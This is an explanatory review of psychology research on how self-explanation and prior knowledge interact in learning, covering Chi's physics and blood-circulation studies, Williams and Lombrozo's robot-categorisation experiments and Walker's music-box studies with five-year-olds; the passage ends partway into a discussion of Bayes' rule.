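# Explanation and prior knowledge in learning: how the effects of explanations depend on what the learner already believes

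## What counts as an explanation and as prior knowledge in these studies?

Since the 1980s, psychologists and education researchers have studied what happens to people's beliefs when they explain something or have it explained to them. Early studies looked at students reading textbooks, and later ones used laboratory tasks. Researchers have repeatedly found that students who explain material to themselves as they study understand it better afterwards. What people already believe also affects what they learn, but how the two influences combine is less obvious. This question has begun to matter outside schools because AI systems now give explanations to people with no training in the subject they ask about.

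### Explanations that learners make and explanations they receive

An explanation answers a "why" or "how" question by showing that the thing explained is an instance of some pattern, cause or principle. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) took this idea from the philosophy of science in *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*. Their examples each explain a single case by a general pattern: avocados are fruits because fruits contain the seed of their plant, and Anna is politically savvy because she comes from a family of activists.

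Some philosophers ground explanation in objective relations in the world, and others in the understanding it produces in somebody. Lombrozo's *Explanation* describes an experiment by Waskan and colleagues in which participants read an article about a scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts. They later had to say whether the article had contained a sentence calling the model an explanation, which it had not. Over 80% wrongly remembered the sentence when the article described the model as one that people could follow, compared with about half when nobody had yet made sense of the model or nobody ever would. Ordinary readers seem to reserve the word "explanation" for something that a person understands.

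In studies of learning, it therefore matters who produces the explanation. A self-explanation is one the learner produces while studying, aloud, in writing or silently, while a given explanation comes from a teacher, a text or a machine. *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* points out that people explaining something to themselves work from their own prior knowledge, whereas people explaining it to someone else have to work from what that person knows. A teacher or a computer program can misjudge what the listener knows. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, a conceptual article on explanation by machines and people, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) warn that a given explanation may leave a false impression of understanding, or no understanding, whatever its quality. Most of the basic experiments concern self-explanations, whereas AI systems provide given ones, and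 evidence about one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

### The self-explanation effect

The best-known finding in the field comes from a study of eight students learning from a physics textbook. Michelene Chi, then at the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to know why some people learn more than others from the same worked example, which is a problem printed with its solution. Such solutions tend to omit the reasons for their steps. In one example, a block hangs from three strings, and the solution treats the knot where the strings meet as the body whose forces must balance, without explaining why it uses the knot rather than the block.

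In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues had students talk aloud while studying three physics examples and then solve 19 problems. Afterwards they split the students into the four better solvers, who averaged 82%, and the four worse, who averaged 46%. The better solvers had produced 15.9 explanations of the physics per example, and the others 4.3. (A later paper from Chi's group gives 15.3 and 2.8, a similar contrast.) The better solvers had also noticed about nine times per example that they did not understand a line, compared with once for the others. Yet on a test before the examples, both groups had stated an average of 5.5 of the 12 components of Newton's laws.

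That last result makes it unlikely that the better solvers simply knew more physics already. But it does not show that explaining caused their success, because the researchers grouped students by outcome. The better solvers may have been more able or more motivated students who also happened to explain more. They also spent longer on each example, 13 minutes compared with 7.4 for the other group.

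In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) therefore asked pupils to explain instead of waiting to see who would. Their 24 eighth-graders, none of whom had taken a biology course, read a 101-sentence text on blood circulation. Fourteen of them explained after each sentence what it meant to them. The other ten read the text twice. From a test before the reading to one after it, the explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the others' by 22. On the harder questions, which required pupils to work out something the text didn't state, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. Researchers call this advantage the self-explanation effect.

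Chi and colleagues counted as a self-explanation any remark that went beyond the text. For example, one pupil read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise and added that it is like a wall and keeps the blood from mixing. This is looser than the definition above, since a remark can add something new without answering a "why" question. The four pupils who made the most such remarks averaged 87 each, and all four ended with a correct picture of the circulation. One of four pupils who averaged 29 remarks did. But the researchers again sorted people by what they chose to do, so the comparison has the same weakness as the physics study.

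### Prior knowledge, true and false

Williams and Lombrozo use "prior knowledge" to mean a learner's beliefs "whether or not they are true". This differs from ordinary speech, in which nobody can know something false, but it makes sense because a learner relies on a false belief exactly as if it were true.

In the circulation study, for example, Chi and colleagues interviewed each pupil before the reading and drew the path of the blood that the pupil's statements implied. Half the pupils believed that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back, with no separate trip to the lungs. About a fifth believed that it leaves the heart and never returns. Only one pupil started with the correct double loop.

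One girl who thought blood travels in a single loop could describe arteries, veins, four chambers and the valves that keep blood moving one way. She also believed, wrongly, that the heart itself cleans the blood and refills it with oxygen. Her case shows that "prior knowledge" covers three different things: how much a learner knows, what the learner believes, and whether those beliefs are true. A test that counts correct answers measures only the first. Two pupils with equal scores may hold quite different false beliefs, or one may hold a false belief where the other has none.

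In both the physics and the circulation study, about a quarter of the self-explanations were wrong, but these did not seem to hold the learners back. A possible reason, Chi and colleagues suggest, is that a pupil who has said something wrong keeps reading and eventually meets a sentence that contradicts it. One boy believed that blood runs from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the left side of the heart, he remarked that it had to be pumped a second time. This interpretation depends on the text always being correct. The researchers also left open whether self-explaining would help with concepts such as force or heat, where beginners often start with entirely the wrong kind of idea.

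### What the comparison group does

Prompting learners to explain can also change how long they study and how much help they get. In the circulation study, the explainers spent an average of two hours and five minutes on the text and the other pupils an hour and six minutes, although the researchers had the other pupils read it twice so that the times would roughly match. The experimenters also stopped the explainers at 22 points to ask what some part of the body was for, and pressed them when an answer was vague. Time, attention, talking and good questions could each account for some of the ten-point difference.

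The control task, meaning whatever the comparison group does instead of explaining, determines which of these possibilities can be ruled out. If the comparison group studies freely for the same fixed number of minutes, extra time can't account for the difference. If it describes the material, it also has to look closely and put things into words, and if it thinks aloud, it also talks. Williams and Lombrozo have used all of these controls. According to a review by Rittle-Johnson and Loehr, summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *Generating the angular velocities of planetary and annular gears*, explainers still do better when the comparison group uses its own study methods for an equal time. Longer study is therefore a poor account of the effect in general, though it may have inflated the 1994 result.

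A well-chosen control task also helps to show what kind of effect explaining has. Williams and Lombrozo distinguish general effects, such as greater attention, which should improve many kinds of learning, from selective effects, which improve some kinds and leave others unchanged or worse. They cite a study in which adults who explained worked examples elaborated the concepts in more detail but learned less of the procedure. Greater attention alone would be unlikely to cause that loss. Researchers have to measure at least two kinds of learning to detect a selective effect.

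There is one more thing the early comparison groups lacked, namely the content of the explanations. The learners who explained had extra information in front of them, of their own making, and the others had none. Perhaps students would learn just as much if someone simply gave them the same explanations, as LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out. This is the place where self-explanations and given explanations meet directly, and the results are untidy:

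- Hausmann and VanLehn had some students explain physics material to themselves and others paraphrase it. Paraphrasing provided explanations worked less well, both on an exam 29 days later and on transfer to new problems, according to the summary in *Creating visual explanations improves learning*.
- In an experiment by van Blankenstein and colleagues, students either listened to an explanation of a problem or produced one, and then read a text. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, report no difference at first, but a month later those who had produced the explanation remembered 25% more of the text.
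- Rittle-Johnson and Loehr found studies pointing both ways and, on balance, no difference. By the Psychonomic Society's account, an explanation from any source beat studying without guidance.

The delay before the test may explain part of the disagreement, since a test on the same day can miss a difference that shows up a month later. Explanations given to learners also don't always help. In an experiment in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people who received highly rated explanations from a language model did no better than people who learned alone, while brief explanations by human experts helped people who started with higher scores. The researchers call these subgroup results exploratory, and the findings concern the models of that time. Still, they are a reason not to expect every machine-written explanation to have the benefits of self-explanation.

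### How two influences combine

Suppose an experimenter gives half of the learners relevant background knowledge, then asks half of each group to explain while the rest study freely. The scores below are invented.

| Average test score (%) | Free study | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Without background knowledge | 40 | 50 |
| With background knowledge | 45 | 75 |

Explaining alone adds 10 points and knowledge alone adds 5, so learners with both would score 55 if the effects simply added up. They score 75, which is 20 points higher. Explaining raises scores by 10 points for learners without the knowledge and by 30 for learners with it. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, and its size is the difference between those two gains: (75 − 45) − (50 − 40) = 20. The interaction is superadditive because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the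 separate effects. If learners with both had scored 52, it would have been subadditive, and if they had scored 55, there would have been no interaction. Calculating the interaction requires scores from all four groups.

In an earlier conference paper, *Explanation Constrains Learning, and Prior Knowledge Constrains Explanation*, Williams and Lombrozo tie each pattern to a different account of how people learn. If explaining raises attention while knowledge separately narrows the possibilities, the effects should be additive. If both make people look for meaningful regularities, the effects should be subadditive, because a learner who has one gains little from the other. A superadditive result would fit the idea that explaining leads people to use knowledge they otherwise wouldn't. Williams and Lombrozo found this last pattern when people sorted pictures of robots into two kinds.

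This arithmetic does not show whether the learners' conclusions are true. If the background knowledge in the table were false, and the test counted how many learners adopted the pattern which that knowledge favours, the same 75 would indicate a superadditive increase in error.

### Why the early classroom findings conflicted

Williams and Lombrozo list earlier studies in which education researchers looked for this interaction in real courses and got contradictory results. Renkl and colleagues found that prompts to explain helped most where students knew least, and McNamara's results suggested the same for training in self-explanation. Chi's group and Rittle-Johnson found no relation between pretest scores and later gains. Other researchers found hints that students with more background produce better explanations, which would give them the advantage.

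Part of the problem was that these researchers relied on differences in knowledge that students already had. A student who knows a lot of biology may also read better or care more about biology, so if that student gains more or less from explaining, researchers cannot tell which of these differences is responsible. Williams and Lombrozo add that the studies varied in how they assessed prior knowledge and in what they counted as explanation and as learning. In the circulation study, for example, the first test covered the heart and blood vessels and did not predict who would benefit, but at least 30% of the pupils' self-explanations drew on common sense and general background, which the test did not cover. Chi and colleagues thought that such general knowledge might play a key role. With 14 explainers, they could also easily have missed a modest relation between test scores and benefit.

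Later meta-analyses pooled many classroom studies, which helps with small samples but not with the differences students bring with them. Researchers can instead control knowledge as well as explaining, by deciding which learners receive a piece of relevant information. Such experiments can test whether explaining makes people use their existing beliefs more than they otherwise would and, if it does, whether their beliefs become more accurate. The classroom studies did not separate these two questions. The answer to the second depends on what the learner already believed. A pupil who relies more on the double-loop model will get more of the circulation right, while one who does the same with the single-loop model may only become better at defending it.

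## Does explaining make people lean more on what they already believe?

Williams and Lombrozo controlled both explaining and prior knowledge in four experiments with 2,186 adults. Participants studied pictures of imaginary robots and tried to work out what separated one kind from another. They typed their own explanations, so all of this evidence concerns self-explanations. The experiments test Williams and Lombrozo's theory of how explaining affects learners, which builds on an idea from philosophy.

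### From unification to a prediction

Between 1974 and 1989, the philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed the view that explaining is a kind of unifying. On this view, an explanation is better if the pattern it appeals to also accounts for facts that had seemed unrelated. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, give the example of Bob, who has a cold. Learning that he caught a germ from somebody explains his cold because germs generally pass between people and make them ill. The same pattern accounts for much else about who falls ill and when.

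This is a view about explanations, and it leaves open what happens to a person who is trying to produce one. Williams and Lombrozo's answer is the subsumptive constraints account. To subsume a case is to place it under a general pattern, and their claim is that the need to do this constrains what a learner looks for. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Since an explanation has to appeal to a pattern, people who try to produce one will look for patterns.
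2. A pattern explains better if it fits more cases and has fewer exceptions. The number of cases to which it correctly applies, seen and unseen, is its scope.
3. Nobody can observe a pattern's scope directly, because most of the cases are unseen. Learners have to estimate it from cues, such as how many of the cases in front of them fit, how well the pattern has held in the past, and anything else they believe about things of that sort.
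4. People who explain have more reason to care about scope than people who merely study, so they should make more use of all these cues, including prior knowledge.

Suppose a zoo visitor wonders why some peafowl are colourful and others drab. Among the birds on view, colour might vary with both sex and size. But the visitor may already believe that males and females often differ in colour, and so expect the pattern based on sex to hold for peafowl elsewhere. A visitor who only looked at the birds, without asking why they differ, would have less reason to draw on that belief.

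If the account is right, relevant knowledge should make more difference to explainers than to other learners, which is the superadditive interaction described earlier. Explainers should also be better at finding patterns that seem broad, but not necessarily at remembering details or listing every pattern. Prior knowledge is only one cue to how broadly a pattern applies, so explaining could make learners rely on it less when other cues are strong enough.

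### The pattern that covers every case

In the 2010 experiments, Williams and Lombrozo tested only whether explaining makes people favour broad patterns, leaving out prior knowledge. They drew eight robots, four named "glorps" and four named "drents". It was easy to see that three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones. The pattern in the feet was harder to see. Every robot had feet of a different shape, but all the glorps' feet came to a point at the bottom and all the drents' feet were flat. Sorting by body shape would therefore classify six of the eight robots correctly, and sorting by feet would classify all eight correctly.

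They ran the experiment three times with different control tasks, and afterwards asked participants what distinguished the two kinds.

| Control task | Reported the feet: explainers | Reported the feet: controls | Reported the bodies: explainers | Reported the bodies: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the robots | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 | 14 of 75 | 40 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 | 29 of 120 | 39 of 120 |
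| Free study | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

Most explainers still missed the foot pattern, but they found it two to four times as often as the controls, who more often relied on body shape instead.

Greater attention does not explain this well. The people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, and they later recognised most of the robots better. They tended to write specific descriptions, such as "triangle" feet, whereas explainers more often used words like "pointy" that apply to several shapes. In the thinking-aloud experiment, Williams and Lombrozo also directed half the participants to the two robots whose bodies broke the body pattern. Of the 60 people who explained those two robots, 26 reported the foot pattern, compared with 8 of the 60 who thought aloud about them. Seeing an exception was evidently not enough to make people look for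 a better pattern.

### Names that bring knowledge to mind

"Glorp" and "drent" mean nothing, so participants had little to judge the patterns by except how many robots fitted each one. Williams and Lombrozo changed the names in their 2013 experiments. Earlier work by Wisniewski and Medin had suggested that names could matter this much. People who believed that sets of children's drawings came from "creative" and "noncreative" children saw different features in them from people who knew the sets only as group 1 and group 2.

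In Experiment 1, 407 students had two minutes to study eight robots. This time, two patterns each fitted all eight. One kind of robot had pointed feet and a shorter left antenna, and the other had flat feet and a shorter right antenna. Half the students were told that the two kinds were called Glorp and Drent, and half that they were called Outdoor and Indoor. People can easily think of a reason why an outdoor robot would need different feet, but not why its left antenna would be shorter. A separate group of students confirmed this by rating foot shape as the most important feature of the Outdoor and Indoor robots.

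Within each half, some students had to explain why robots 1 to 4 might be of one kind and robots 5 to 8 of the other. The rest saw each robot's kind and studied freely. Everyone then sorted 15 new robots. Most of these had features that suggested different kinds, so students' choices showed whether they were sorting by feet, by antennae or by overall resemblance to a robot they had studied.

| Basis for sorting (%) | Glorp/Drent, free study | Glorp/Drent, explaining | Outdoor/Indoor, free study | Outdoor/Indoor, explaining |
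|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet | 36 | 32 | 30 | 61 |
| Antennae | 21 | 60 | 16 | 30 |
| Resemblance | 42 | 7 | 50 | 7 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The row for feet shows the interaction. With meaningless names and free study, 36% of students sorted by feet. The figure was 4 points lower with explaining alone and 6 points lower with informative names alone. If the two effects added up, 26% of the students with both would have sorted by feet, but 61% did, 35 points more. Knowing whether the robots worked outdoors or indoors made a large difference to students who explained, but no noticeable difference to those who studied freely.

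In the row for antennae, the joint effect has the opposite sign. Explaining raised sorting by antennae from 21% to 60% when the names were meaningless, but only from 16% to 30% when they were informative. Across both rows, 92% of explainers with meaningless names and 91% of those with informative names used one of the two patterns. Explaining thus made students rely on a pattern to about the same extent whatever the robots were called, and the names affected which pattern they used.

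Williams and Lombrozo also asked students directly whether they could tell the two kinds apart by their feet or their antennae, and how. The answers showed the same kind of interaction for feet, but it was weaker and only just reached statistical significance. Williams and Lombrozo had first reported this design in a conference paper on 240 students. Its figures for sorting by feet are similar: 35% and 35% in free study, and 32% and 67% among explainers. However, both papers report the same test statistic for the interaction, 7.27, so they probably share many of their participants, and the conference paper is probably not a separate confirmation.

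### One pattern more often, but not two

The students who studied freely in Experiment 1 might have been less engaged than those who had to type an explanation, so in Experiment 2 Williams and Lombrozo had the control group write too. They recruited 554 people online and asked some to explain and the others to write out their thoughts while learning to sort the robots. Both groups wrote about the same amount, an average of 18 words for explainers and 19.5 for the others, and similar shares of each group mentioned the names of the two kinds of robot (64% and 58%). People who both explained and had informative names were again the most likely to find the foot pattern, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

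This experiment also included more patterns to find. Feet and arms each distinguished all eight robots, and body shape and antenna length each distinguished six. A general increase in attention or pattern-seeking should have helped explainers find several of these. But in both experiments, Williams and Lombrozo found that explainers were less likely than controls to find no pattern and more likely to find exactly one, but not significantly more likely to find two or more.

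Among people who had found one of the patterns that fitted every robot, explainers were also less likely than controls to have found another. Williams and Lombrozo suggest that explaining may even hinder further discovery. The comparison can't establish that, because it includes only people who found a pattern, and explaining changes who those people are. Suppose 10 people in every 100 find two patterns whether or not they explain, and explaining raises the number who find at least one from 40 to 80. Among those who find at least one, the proportion who find two then falls from a quarter to an eighth, even though explaining hasn't prevented anyone from finding a second pattern.

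The results for body shape are better evidence that explaining has a drawback, because the comparison includes everyone. Explainers in Experiment 2 were less likely than the others to report that body shape differed between the two kinds of robot. But someone who noticed that two robots broke the body pattern might reasonably have answered that body shape didn't indicate a robot's kind, so explainers may have seen more than they reported. It is safer to conclude that explaining helps people find a pattern that satisfies them but does little to help them find others.

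Prior knowledge may work differently in this respect. In Experiment 1, students who saw informative names appeared more likely to find both patterns, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Williams and Lombrozo speculate that knowledge makes the material easier to take in and remember, even the parts unrelated to that knowledge.

### Choosing between patterns already in view

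People who explain may rely on a pattern more just because they are more likely to have noticed it. For Experiment 3, Williams and Lombrozo made both patterns hard to miss by enlarging the feet and antennae, colouring them black and making them identical within each kind. Only 11% of the 543 participants reported no difference between the kinds, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. Any remaining effect of explaining would therefore have to come from how people judged the patterns.

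They also tested a case in which prior knowledge favored one pattern and the number of robots favored the other. When the robots were named Outdoor and Indoor, the foot pattern fitted the names, but a box marked "unknown" hid the feet of two robots. Participants could therefore confirm the foot pattern for only six of the eight robots, but the antenna pattern for all eight. Other participants learned about Receiver and Transmitter robots, to make sure that the result did not depend on something peculiar to feet. Here the antenna pattern fitted the names, and the box hid two pairs of antennae. No robot in either version contradicted the pattern that fitted the names, so participants who preferred it were filling a gap in the evidence and did not have to ignore a counterexample.

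Participants then sorted two new robots whose feet suggested one kind and whose antennae suggested another. Those who had explained and seen informative names relied more on the pattern that fitted the names than any of the other three groups did. The differences were between 0.37 and 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as small to medium.

Williams and Lombrozo also measured beliefs about scope. They asked participants to estimate how many out of every 100 robots of each kind would have a certain feature, and subtracted the robots that would break a pattern from those that would fit it. On this measure, every group on average gave a higher score to the pattern they had seen in all eight robots. What varied was the size of its lead:

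| Lead of the fully visible pattern (points) | Free study | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless names | 11.1 | 17.0 |
| Informative names | 18.3 | 6.5 |

With informative names, explaining reduced the lead by almost 12 points. Explainers had the same evidence as the others and noticed equally well how many robots displayed each pattern, but they gave more weight to the pattern that made sense to them. With meaningless names, explainers leaned further towards the fully visible pattern. This second difference could be chance (p = 0.097), but we would expect it if explaining makes people more sensitive to whatever cues they have to a pattern's scope. Without useful prior knowledge, they would rely more on the number of robots displaying each pattern.

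### When a coin flip decides the names

Explainers might be using prior knowledge to estimate scope, as the account claims, or they might just like answers that make sense. In Experiment 4, Williams and Lombrozo tried to separate these possibilities by making the knowledge useless for estimating scope. They showed 682 people online just two robots, one of each kind, with every feature visible. The kinds were named either Outdoor and Indoor or Receiver and Transmitter, and everyone read what such robots did. Some participants also read that the aliens flipped a coin as each robot left the factory to decide its kind. If a coin flip decides the kind, one outdoor robot's pointed feet are an accident and give no reason to expect pointed feet on other outdoor robots.

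People sorted new robots as predicted. Without the story about the coin, explainers relied more on the pattern that fitted the names than people who wrote out their thoughts did, by 0.25 standard deviations. With the story, the two groups did not reliably differ. The story reduced reliance on that pattern more among explainers (by 0.58 standard deviations) than among the others (by 0.24).

The estimates of scope did not follow it. The next table shows how much broader people judged the pattern that fitted the names to be than the other pattern.

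| Lead of the pattern that fitted the names (points) | Writing thoughts | Explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin flip | 9.1 | 16.9 | 7.8 |
| Coin flip | 3.5 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

According to the account, the difference in the bottom row should have disappeared. Instead, explaining increased the lead by exactly as much when participants had reason to think the names were irrelevant as when they didn't. Williams and Lombrozo acknowledge this, but point out that explainers did take the coin into account in another way, by giving lower estimates for both patterns. Averaged over the two patterns, explainers' estimates were 38.2 without the coin and 21.6 with it, while the other group's hardly changed (32.9 and 29.9). So explainers understood that the coin made any pattern less likely to hold, but still favoured the one that fitted what they knew.

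It is unclear how much weight this result deserves. The story was odd, since participants read that outdoor robots work on outdoor terrain and then that a coin flip decides which robots are outdoor robots. Some may have assumed that the aliens built the feet to suit the job. The estimates also varied widely between individuals. But asking how many unseen robots have a feature is the closest these experiments come to measuring scope itself, and the theory fit those answers less well than it fit the sorting results. One possible reading is that people who explain lean on beliefs that seem relevant even after learning of a reason not to.

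Experiment 4 also compared two different pieces of knowledge, whereas the earlier experiments had compared knowledge with none. Among people who had not read about the coin, those who wrote out their thoughts put the foot pattern 12.3 points ahead of the antenna pattern when the names were Outdoor and Indoor, and 3.9 points behind when they were Receiver and Transmitter. Explainers put it 25.3 points ahead and 10.4 behind. Changing the names thus moved judgments by about 16 points among those who wrote out their thoughts and by about 36 among explainers. So when the task was simple enough, people used their knowledge even without explaining, and explaining roughly doubled its influence. Experiment 1, where the names made no difference without explaining, could have suggested that people use their knowledge only when asked "why".

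### How far the experiments support the conclusion

A prompt to explain could act as a hint, because people asked why certain robots might be Outdoor robots may infer that the experimenter has a pattern in mind. To check for this, Williams and Lombrozo asked participants in Experiment 1 how likely it was that a single feature could sort all the robots. Among those who had not found a pattern, explainers put the chance at 45% on average and free studiers at 34%. The researchers treat this as no difference because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it is in the direction a hint would produce. In the 2010 experiment with free study, explainers gave a slightly lower figure than the others, 38% against 42%.

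A hint that some pattern exists would not account for people choosing the one that fits the names, but a hint to think about what the names mean might. The question "why might these be Outdoor robots?" prompts people to think about what "outdoor" means more directly than the control tasks do. Williams and Lombrozo reply that both groups mentioned the names about equally often in what they wrote, except in the coin-flip condition, where explainers mentioned them less. The control groups therefore probably had not overlooked the names, although a person can copy down a name without thinking about its meaning. This may be more a description of how explaining works than an objection, because answering a "why" question about an outdoor robot requires considering what being an outdoor robot involves.

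People who explained without a prompt provide some further evidence. When Williams and Lombrozo asked the free studiers in Experiment 1 whether they had been trying to explain the robots, about 60% said yes. With informative names, 52% of those who said yes had found the foot pattern, compared with 24% of the rest. With meaningless names, the figures were 34% and 17%. These people had no prompt that could have given them a hint, but they chose for themselves whether to explain, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. The interaction with the names was also not statistically significant in this smaller group. Because so many free studiers explained without being asked, the experiments compared people who explained more with people who explained less, which may have made the effect look smaller than it is.

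The objection that the groups differed in effort is weaker, because the groups that wrote out their thoughts wrote at least as much as the explainers. In Experiment 4 they wrote more, an average of 33 words compared with 28.

The statistical evidence is adequate but not overwhelming. Despite large samples, the interaction only just reached significance for the patterns students reported in Experiment 1 and for sorting in Experiment 3. Apart from the striking table in Experiment 1, the differences were mostly modest. But the same interaction appeared with students and with people recruited online, with two sets of names, and against two control tasks. *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, by Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues, reports a consistent result in younger learners: five-year-olds who explained also favoured a hypothesis that fit prior knowledge.

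It is less clear how far the result extends beyond robots. The knowledge involved was little more than the thought that outdoor ground differs from indoor floors. Nobody had held it for years, defended it in an argument or built other beliefs on it. All the participants presumably knew about floors and rough ground already, and the names only made that knowledge seem relevant to some of them. The experiments therefore compare people who have a relevant belief in mind with people who don't, whereas the earlier classroom studies tried to compare experts with beginners.

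They also don't measure whether people who lean on their beliefs get things right. In Experiment 1, both patterns fitted every robot, so a student who sorted by feet was no more correct than one who sorted by antennae. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in *The Hazards of Explanation* that explaining can lead people to overgeneralise a pattern that has exceptions.

Williams and Lombrozo concede that their evidence for the role of scope is indirect, because they never observed anyone consulting a belief to estimate how far a pattern extends. They argue that explaining made people respond more to the number of robots that fitted the pattern, the presence of relevant knowledge, the content of that knowledge, and the story about the coin. These all bear on scope and seem to have little else in common. The estimates in Experiment 4 are the main result that does not fit this argument.

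### Explaining as a way of comparing

Another proposal is that explaining helps because it makes people compare things. To explain why a robot is a glorp, a person has to look at how it resembles other glorps and differs from drents. Comparing is known to help people see what different-looking things have in common, such as the pointed bottom shared by a triangular foot and a diamond-shaped one.

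Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*, tested this with robots that again had meaningless names. In their first experiment, with 157 adults, they asked some people to explain why each robot belonged to its kind and others to list similarities and differences between pairs. Participants then rated how much comparing they had done, from 1 to 7. Those prompted only to explain averaged 5.5, and those prompted only to compare averaged 4.5. The explainers were also more likely to find a pattern that fitted all eight robots, while the instruction to compare pairs made people less likely to find one.

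The kind of comparison seems to matter. In a second experiment, with 497 people, those who compared all four robots of a kind at once found the complete patterns more often than those who compared pairs, although explainers who studied whole groups still did better. In a third experiment, with 284 people, Edwards and colleagues estimated how much of the benefit of explaining came through comparing whole groups. A prompt to explain multiplied the odds of finding a complete pattern by about 2.5. Among people who reported the same amount of group comparison, it still multiplied them by about 2.1. By this estimate, comparison accounts for some of the effect but not most.

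The estimate is rough, because it depends on people's memory of what they had been doing, and everyone could see all eight robots throughout, which encouraged comparison in every group. In the third experiment, too, people told to compare whole groups did not do reliably better than those told to compare pairs.

Edwards and colleagues consider comparison compatible with the subsumptive constraints account, because people who want a broad pattern compare cases to find one. The results for partial patterns support this view. Studying whole groups made people more likely to report both the patterns that fitted all eight robots and those that fitted only six. Explaining also made people more likely to report the complete patterns, but it did not increase reports of the partial ones and sometimes reduced them. Comparison seems to help people find patterns of every kind, and the wish to explain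 seems to make them choose among those patterns. Since the names in these experiments were meaningless, the results do not show whether explaining makes people rely more on prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge could affect which patterns people think of or how they judge those patterns. The conference abstract *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* reports an experiment designed to separate these two steps, in which explaining helped people come up with hypotheses. This benefit cannot fully account for the results with the informatively named robots, because in Experiment 3 nearly everyone had noticed a difference between the kinds of robot, and explaining still affected which pattern they trusted.

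Recent work with children shows that explaining and comparing depend closely on each other. In *Comparison helps children form broad explanations*, Zheng and Gentner (2026) showed 52 five- and six-year-olds pictures of four gardens, one at a time. The two gardens with red soil grew sick carrots, and the two with brown soil grew healthy ones. One of the red gardens also had a broken sprinkler and the other a shady tree, so a child could blame the soil for both or find a separate cause for each. The experimenter asked every child why some carrots were sick. The experimenter then showed the pictures again, leaving them on the table for half the children and taking each one away before showing the next for the other half.

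The children then predicted what would grow in four new gardens, in which the sprinkler and the tree stood on brown soil. Those who could still see the original pictures made an average of 3.4 of the four predictions in line with the soil, compared with 1.2 for those who couldn't. Poor memory probably doesn't explain the difference, since nearly all the children in both groups remembered which gardens had sick carrots. But seeing the pictures was not enough on its own. In a later experiment, another 26 children could see all the pictures but did not have to explain the sick carrots first, and only 8 of them predicted entirely by soil, compared with 19 of the 26 who had both the question and the pictures.

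Four-year-olds needed more help. They were more likely to give the soil as the explanation when the experimenter put the matching gardens side by side and asked how they were alike. Zheng and Gentner suggest that children this age know too little about how plants grow to see that comparing the gardens would help. If they are right, prior knowledge affects explaining at an earlier stage than the robot experiments could detect, by influencing what people think to compare.

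## What does explaining do when beliefs and evidence conflict?

In the 2013 robot experiments, participants could prefer the pattern that fitted their knowledge without having to ignore any robots that contradicted it. People often face a harder choice between a plausible belief and observations that contradict it. Researchers have studied that choice mostly with self-explanations, and some of the clearest results come from young children.

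### Three versions of a music machine

Walker and colleagues showed 114 five-year-olds a box that played a tune when certain wooden blocks were on it. An experimenter secretly worked the box by remote control. Each child watched eight blocks go on the box one at a time, and four of them set off the music. After each block, the experimenter asked half the children why it did or didn't make the box play, and asked the other half only what had happened. The blocks stayed on the table, sorted into those that worked and those that didn't, so the children didn't have to remember which was which. The children then judged which of two new blocks would make the box play.

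The experimenters ran three studies with different children and different blocks. In Study 1, with 42 children, each block had two coloured Lego pieces. The colour of one piece predicted the outcome for all eight blocks and the colour of the other for six, and children had no reason to expect either to matter more. In Study 2, with 36 children, the blocks that worked were large and silver and the others were small and purple, so colour and size predicted the outcome equally well. But size was the more plausible cause, because five-year-olds tend to expect big, heavy things to have stronger effects. A third of the explainers in Study 1 had mentioned the blocks' weight, although those blocks were all the same size.

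In Study 3, also with 36 children, the evidence conflicted with prior belief. Colour fitted the results for all eight blocks, but size fitted only six, because one small block worked and one large block didn't.

| Study | Alternative to the colour that fitted all eight blocks | Choices by that colour, out of 2: explainers | Choices by that colour, out of 2: controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another colour, fitting six | 1.34 | 0.98 |
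| 2 | Size, fitting eight | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 3 | Size, fitting six | 1.22 | 1.78 |

Explaining made children follow the evidence more closely in Study 1 and less closely in Study 3, although the weaker pattern had two exceptions in both studies. This suggests that explaining does more than draw attention to exceptions, which should have had the same effect each time. The explainers in Study 3 had noticed the colour pattern, which the evidence favoured. When the choice was between two colours or between two sizes, they answered 3.28 of 4 questions correctly, not reliably fewer than the controls' 3.67. Explaining weakened their reliance on colour without reversing it, as they still followed colour in 61% of the choices that set it against size, compared with 89% for the controls.

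Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. An earlier conference paper by Walker, Williams and colleagues, *Explaining Influences Children’s Reliance on Evidence and Prior Knowledge in Causal Induction*, describes what seem to be the same 42 children as in Study 1 but puts the controls at 0.81, not 0.98. Only the lower figure fits the test statistic that both papers report, so the real difference was probably larger than the table suggests. In Study 2, the printed averages and standard deviations imply a difference just short of statistical significance, but the paper reports a significant one. The figures for Study 3 are consistent, but each group had only 18 children.

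The conference paper also includes 36 six-year-olds in Study 3. With both ages combined, explainers followed colour in 64% of choices and controls in 83%, which implies about 67% and 77% for the six-year-olds alone. That gap is roughly a third of the gap among five-year-olds, but the difference between the ages could easily be due to chance.

### How far should the evidence have moved them?

Holding on to a belief after seeing exceptions isn't always a mistake. It depends on how good the reasons for the belief were and how much the exceptions count against it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines the two:

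odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other

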